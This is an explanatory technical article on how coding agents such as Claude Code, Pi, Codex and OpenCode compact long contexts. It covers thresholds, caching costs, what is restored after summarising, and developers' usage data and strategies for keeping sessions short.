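Claude Code 2.1.334, released on 1 December, lowered the default window to about 400,000 tokens on most current million-token models, according to oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.334* (2026), a Japanese summary of the release notes. The new default also applies to scripted runs. Anthropic is rolling it out in stages, so two people using the same model may have different defaults for a while. Running `/autocompact` without a value shows the current setting. In *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right* (2026), software engineer Ryan Spletzer describes being offered the new setting on 5 December, after an update.

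Compaction starts a little before the context reaches the set size. With a window of 400,000 tokens, it runs at about 367,000, according to the newer documentation quoted in *Claude Code Auto Compact Across 15 Agents* (Raja, 2026). The gap is 33,000 tokens, the same as between 967,000 and a million. Part of this gap is reserved for the summary. According to the unofficial notes *auto compaction*, the reserve is 20,000 tokens because 99.99% of summaries fit in about 17,000.

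If the gap is also 33,000 tokens with a 200,000-token window, compaction starts at 167,000. That is consistent with Busch and colleagues' Claude Code sessions at that setting, where the largest context was 169,000 tokens. The last column below uses the earlier example run, which starts with 15,000 tokens and adds 2,500 per call.

| Auto-compact window | Compaction starts at about | Calls before the first compaction |
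|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 167,000 | 61 |
| 400,000 | 367,000 | 141 |
| 1,000,000 | 967,000 | 381 |

Single bug fixes rarely reach these limits. Only 0.5% of the SWE-bench runs that Shum and colleagues measured were longer than 128,000 tokens, so the choice of setting matters mainly for bigger jobs and for sessions in which a user gives the agent one task after another.

### Cost

In documentation that Raja quotes, Anthropic gives cost as the reason to compact sooner, because early compaction shrinks every later request and so saves tokens in a long session. A call at 967,000 tokens rereads 2.6 times as much cached text as a call at 367,000.

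Long contexts also make pauses more expensive, because Anthropic keeps the cache for only an hour on a subscription and five minutes by default with an API key.

Compaction also costs more after a pause. Raja estimates the cost in weighted tokens, which count each token by its relative price, with ordinary input at 1, a cache read at 0.1, a cache write at 1.25 or 2, and output at 5. One compaction cost 31,000–33,000 weighted tokens while the history was still in the cache and 186,000–189,000 after it had expired. These estimates are based on the text of the summaries, not on bills.

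That sixfold difference probably explains a feature that annoyed some users in October. Claude Code had begun to compact idle sessions, printing the message "Compacted while idle, before the prompt cache expired". *`Compacted while idle, before the prompt cache expired` が出たときにまず見ること* (claudehowto, 2026) collects two complaints from the product's issue tracker. One user with several long sessions open objected that Claude Code compressed their context with no warning and no way to opt out. Another reported idle compactions at 384,502 and 674,652 tokens in a million-token window, far from the limit.

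### Quality

Anthropic also gives reasons related to quality, but as general advice that it doesn't tie to 400,000 tokens. Its April 2026 guide, *Using Claude Code*, describes context degradation as a "slight impact on performance".

The guide also describes how automatic compaction goes wrong. Suppose compaction runs after a long debugging session, and the user then writes "now fix that other warning we saw in bar.ts". The summary is about the debugging, so it may leave out the warning. The model could not predict the next request, and it wrote the summary when its context was longest and its reliability therefore lowest. Anthropic advises compacting by hand before that point, with a short instruction about what comes next. A million-token window leaves more time to do so.

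This is an argument for compacting at a good moment, not for any particular limit. In its documentation for the Fable models, Anthropic encourages users to hand over larger tasks, because these models hold long sessions "without losing the thread". Spletzer reads the new default as a sign that Anthropic sees quality fall past a certain length. He may be right, but the stated reason is cost, and the best evidence on the question supports that explanation. In Busch and colleagues' comparison, a 200,000-token window halved the cost of Claude Code sessions and left the success rate unchanged.

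### What comes back after compaction

Claude Code replaces the conversation with a structured summary and then restores some exact text. According to Anthropic, it rereads up to five files that the agent opened or changed earlier, prioritizing the latest changes. For any file longer than 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. The simulated session described at the start omits this step, and after compaction it has about 1,700 tokens besides the start-up content, fewer than auth.ts alone.

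Five files of 5,000 tokens each total 25,000 tokens, or about 7% of the context that the summary replaces at the new default. The design therefore assumes that an agent in the middle of a job needs little exact code at one time, that this code is most likely in files that have just changed, and that the current copy on disk is more useful than the old copy in the history. If a file is too long, the agent can use its path to open the part it needs.

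All four files in the simulated bug fix would return to the context. A file that the agent has read but has no reason to change, like rates.py in the invoice example, may be left out. If five other files have changed more recently, the agent has to rely on the summary for the argument order of `convert` or open rates.py again.

Claude Code reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md file after summarizing the conversation, but rules tied to particular files or folders are summarized with everything else and return only when the agent next touches a matching file. Claude Code also restores optional instruction files that the agent has used, but it cuts off the ends of long ones and drops the oldest files if the total is too large. Anthropic therefore recommends putting rules that must always hold in the main file.

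### Pi, Codex and OpenCode

Pi compacts when the context nears the model's limit. It checks after a turn ends so that calls within the turn can keep using the cache. It compacts mid-turn only if the provider returns an overflow error. After compacting, Pi keeps recent conversation word for word, whereas Claude Code rereads files. Earendil estimates that the 20,000 tokens Pi keeps cover roughly 5 to 20 turns. If an agent read three files thirty calls ago, the kept text would not include them, but it would include the exact output of the agent's latest test.

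Pi generates the summary in a separate request with its own system prompt, so the request can go to a cheaper model but can't use the cached history. The summary is plain text, so a user can read and correct it, and any other model can continue from it.

Codex differs most on this point. *Context Compaction Deep Dive*, a comparison from the time of GPT-5.3-Codex, describes compaction on OpenAI's servers that returns an encrypted item, which Codex sends back with later requests and only OpenAI can decrypt. The item may preserve more than a written summary could, but the user can't check whether it has the right function signature, and another company's model can't use it. Codex has a default limit for each model, and users can set their own, but from version 0.100.0 on it silently reduced any limit above 90% of the window to 90%. According to a bug report for version 0.118, Codex compacted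 about twice as often as it had two versions earlier, which doubled or tripled the tokens used for the same work.

OpenCode masks old tool results before it summarises. It removes them only if that frees more than 20,000 tokens, and it never removes the latest 40,000. The minimum makes sense because removing results breaks the cache, which isn't worthwhile for a small saving.

### How often agents reach the limit

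No maker appears to have published how full its users' windows get or how often their sessions compact. The most detailed public counts come from one developer. Ramiz Raja runs about 15 Claude Code agents in three layers. Leads work all day and coordinate several projects, project managers run one project each, and workers do a single coding task and exit. Over seven days, with the auto-compact window at 200,000 tokens, Raja counted these compactions:

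| Role | Median per session | 90th percentile | Median per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 14 | 148 | – |
| Project manager | 2 | 18 | 1.7 |
| Worker | 1 | 6 | 4.8 |

At 4.8 compactions an hour, a worker fills its context about every 12 minutes. A typical worker session has only one compaction because it is short. Leads compact the most although they write no code, which suggests that session length matters more than the kind of work.

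Raja then gave project managers and workers a 400,000-token window. Over the next 24 hours, project managers compacted a median of once per session, and workers logged no compactions across 149 runs. The comparison is loose because it sets one day of data against seven, and Raja did not measure whether the larger window cost less per task.

The same transcripts allow a rough comparison between compacting and starting afresh. Over the next 20 calls, project managers used 415,000 weighted tokens after a compaction and 361,000 after a fresh start, while leads used 425,000 after either. These figures leave out the compaction itself and the note an agent writes before a fresh start, which use about the same number of weighted tokens if the cache is still valid. The project managers' figures also come from 1,110 compactions but only 42 fresh starts. Most of those fresh starts were not deliberate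 clears, since Raja had only three on record.

Raja ran a week-long pilot in which one project-manager agent cleared its session whenever it finished a task, while two others carried on as before. The first used 44% fewer weighted tokens than in the previous week, but the other two also used 37% and 25% fewer. Three other changes to the set-up happened in the same days, including the larger context window, which the pilot agent got before the others. Raja concluded that the pilot showed no clear saving and ended the experiment.

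Other figures rest on less evidence. *Context Compaction Deep Dive* estimates that a Codex session on a moderately complex feature reaches 150,000 to 200,000 tokens after 20 to 30 minutes. コータロー, in *Claude Code の1応答あたりの文脈を476kから115kへ*, reports cutting the context per response from 476,000 tokens to 115,000, partly by writing a handoff note, clearing the session and reloading the note. Contexts of nearly half a million tokens therefore occur in ordinary work.

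Developers who routinely fill a large context window are probably not typical. As of August 2026, Anthropic put the average cost of Claude Code in companies at about $13 per developer per active day, and said the cost stayed below $30 for 90% of users. Busch and colleagues' sessions with a million-token window cost an average of $14.34 each. The two averages involve different mixes of models, but a developer who filled a large window every day would probably spend well above Anthropic's average.

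### Keeping the session or keeping it short

People who want to keep the whole session mostly fear losing a detail without anyone noticing. Zivtech's *The Economics of Claude Code* describes a migration to Drupal, a system for managing websites. At turn 8, the developer told Claude that a database column could hold only 128 characters, not 255. Twenty turns later, automatic compaction dropped that detail. Claude worked with the wrong length for ten turns, and the developer noticed only when the migration failed on a test server. Undoing and redoing the work took another fifteen turns. The article estimates the waste at $3 to $4, but the same mistake in a live system could cost far more.

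Spletzer tries to stay under 200,000 tokens in Claude Code and other tools, whatever the size of the context window. He had earlier wished for a limit of about 300,000, because 200,000 sometimes felt cramped. He now treats 400,000 as a budget and keeps the rest of the million for the occasional giant log file or long investigation. For larger jobs, he recommends splitting the work into small pieces and giving some to subagents. Chill 77 (2026), in *【Day 5】Claude context window 是什麼*, came to a similar view after putting a whole repository into a million-token context and asking one specific question. The answer was vague and cited an unrelated file, and rewriting the question three times didn't help.

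Both camps distrust automatic compaction. Spletzer says you never want to reach it, and he keeps sessions short to avoid it, while others would use a larger window. Raja accepts a fixed number of compactions (five for a lead, three for a project manager, one for a worker). After that, the agent writes a handoff note and a script restarts it.

Compaction rules given as a percentage work less well now that context windows are larger. *Context Compaction Deep Dive* reports that experienced users advise compacting Claude Code's context at 60% of capacity. That is 120,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window but 600,000 in a million-token window, well above the new default.

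Anthropic's April guide suggests asking, for each tool result, whether the agent will need the output again or just the conclusion. If only the conclusion matters, a subagent can do the reading. If the agent has read the right files and then tried a fix that failed, the guide recommends rewinding to just after the reads and adding a sentence about what went wrong. This removes the failed attempt but keeps the files in context, and the cache still works for everything before that point because it is unchanged.
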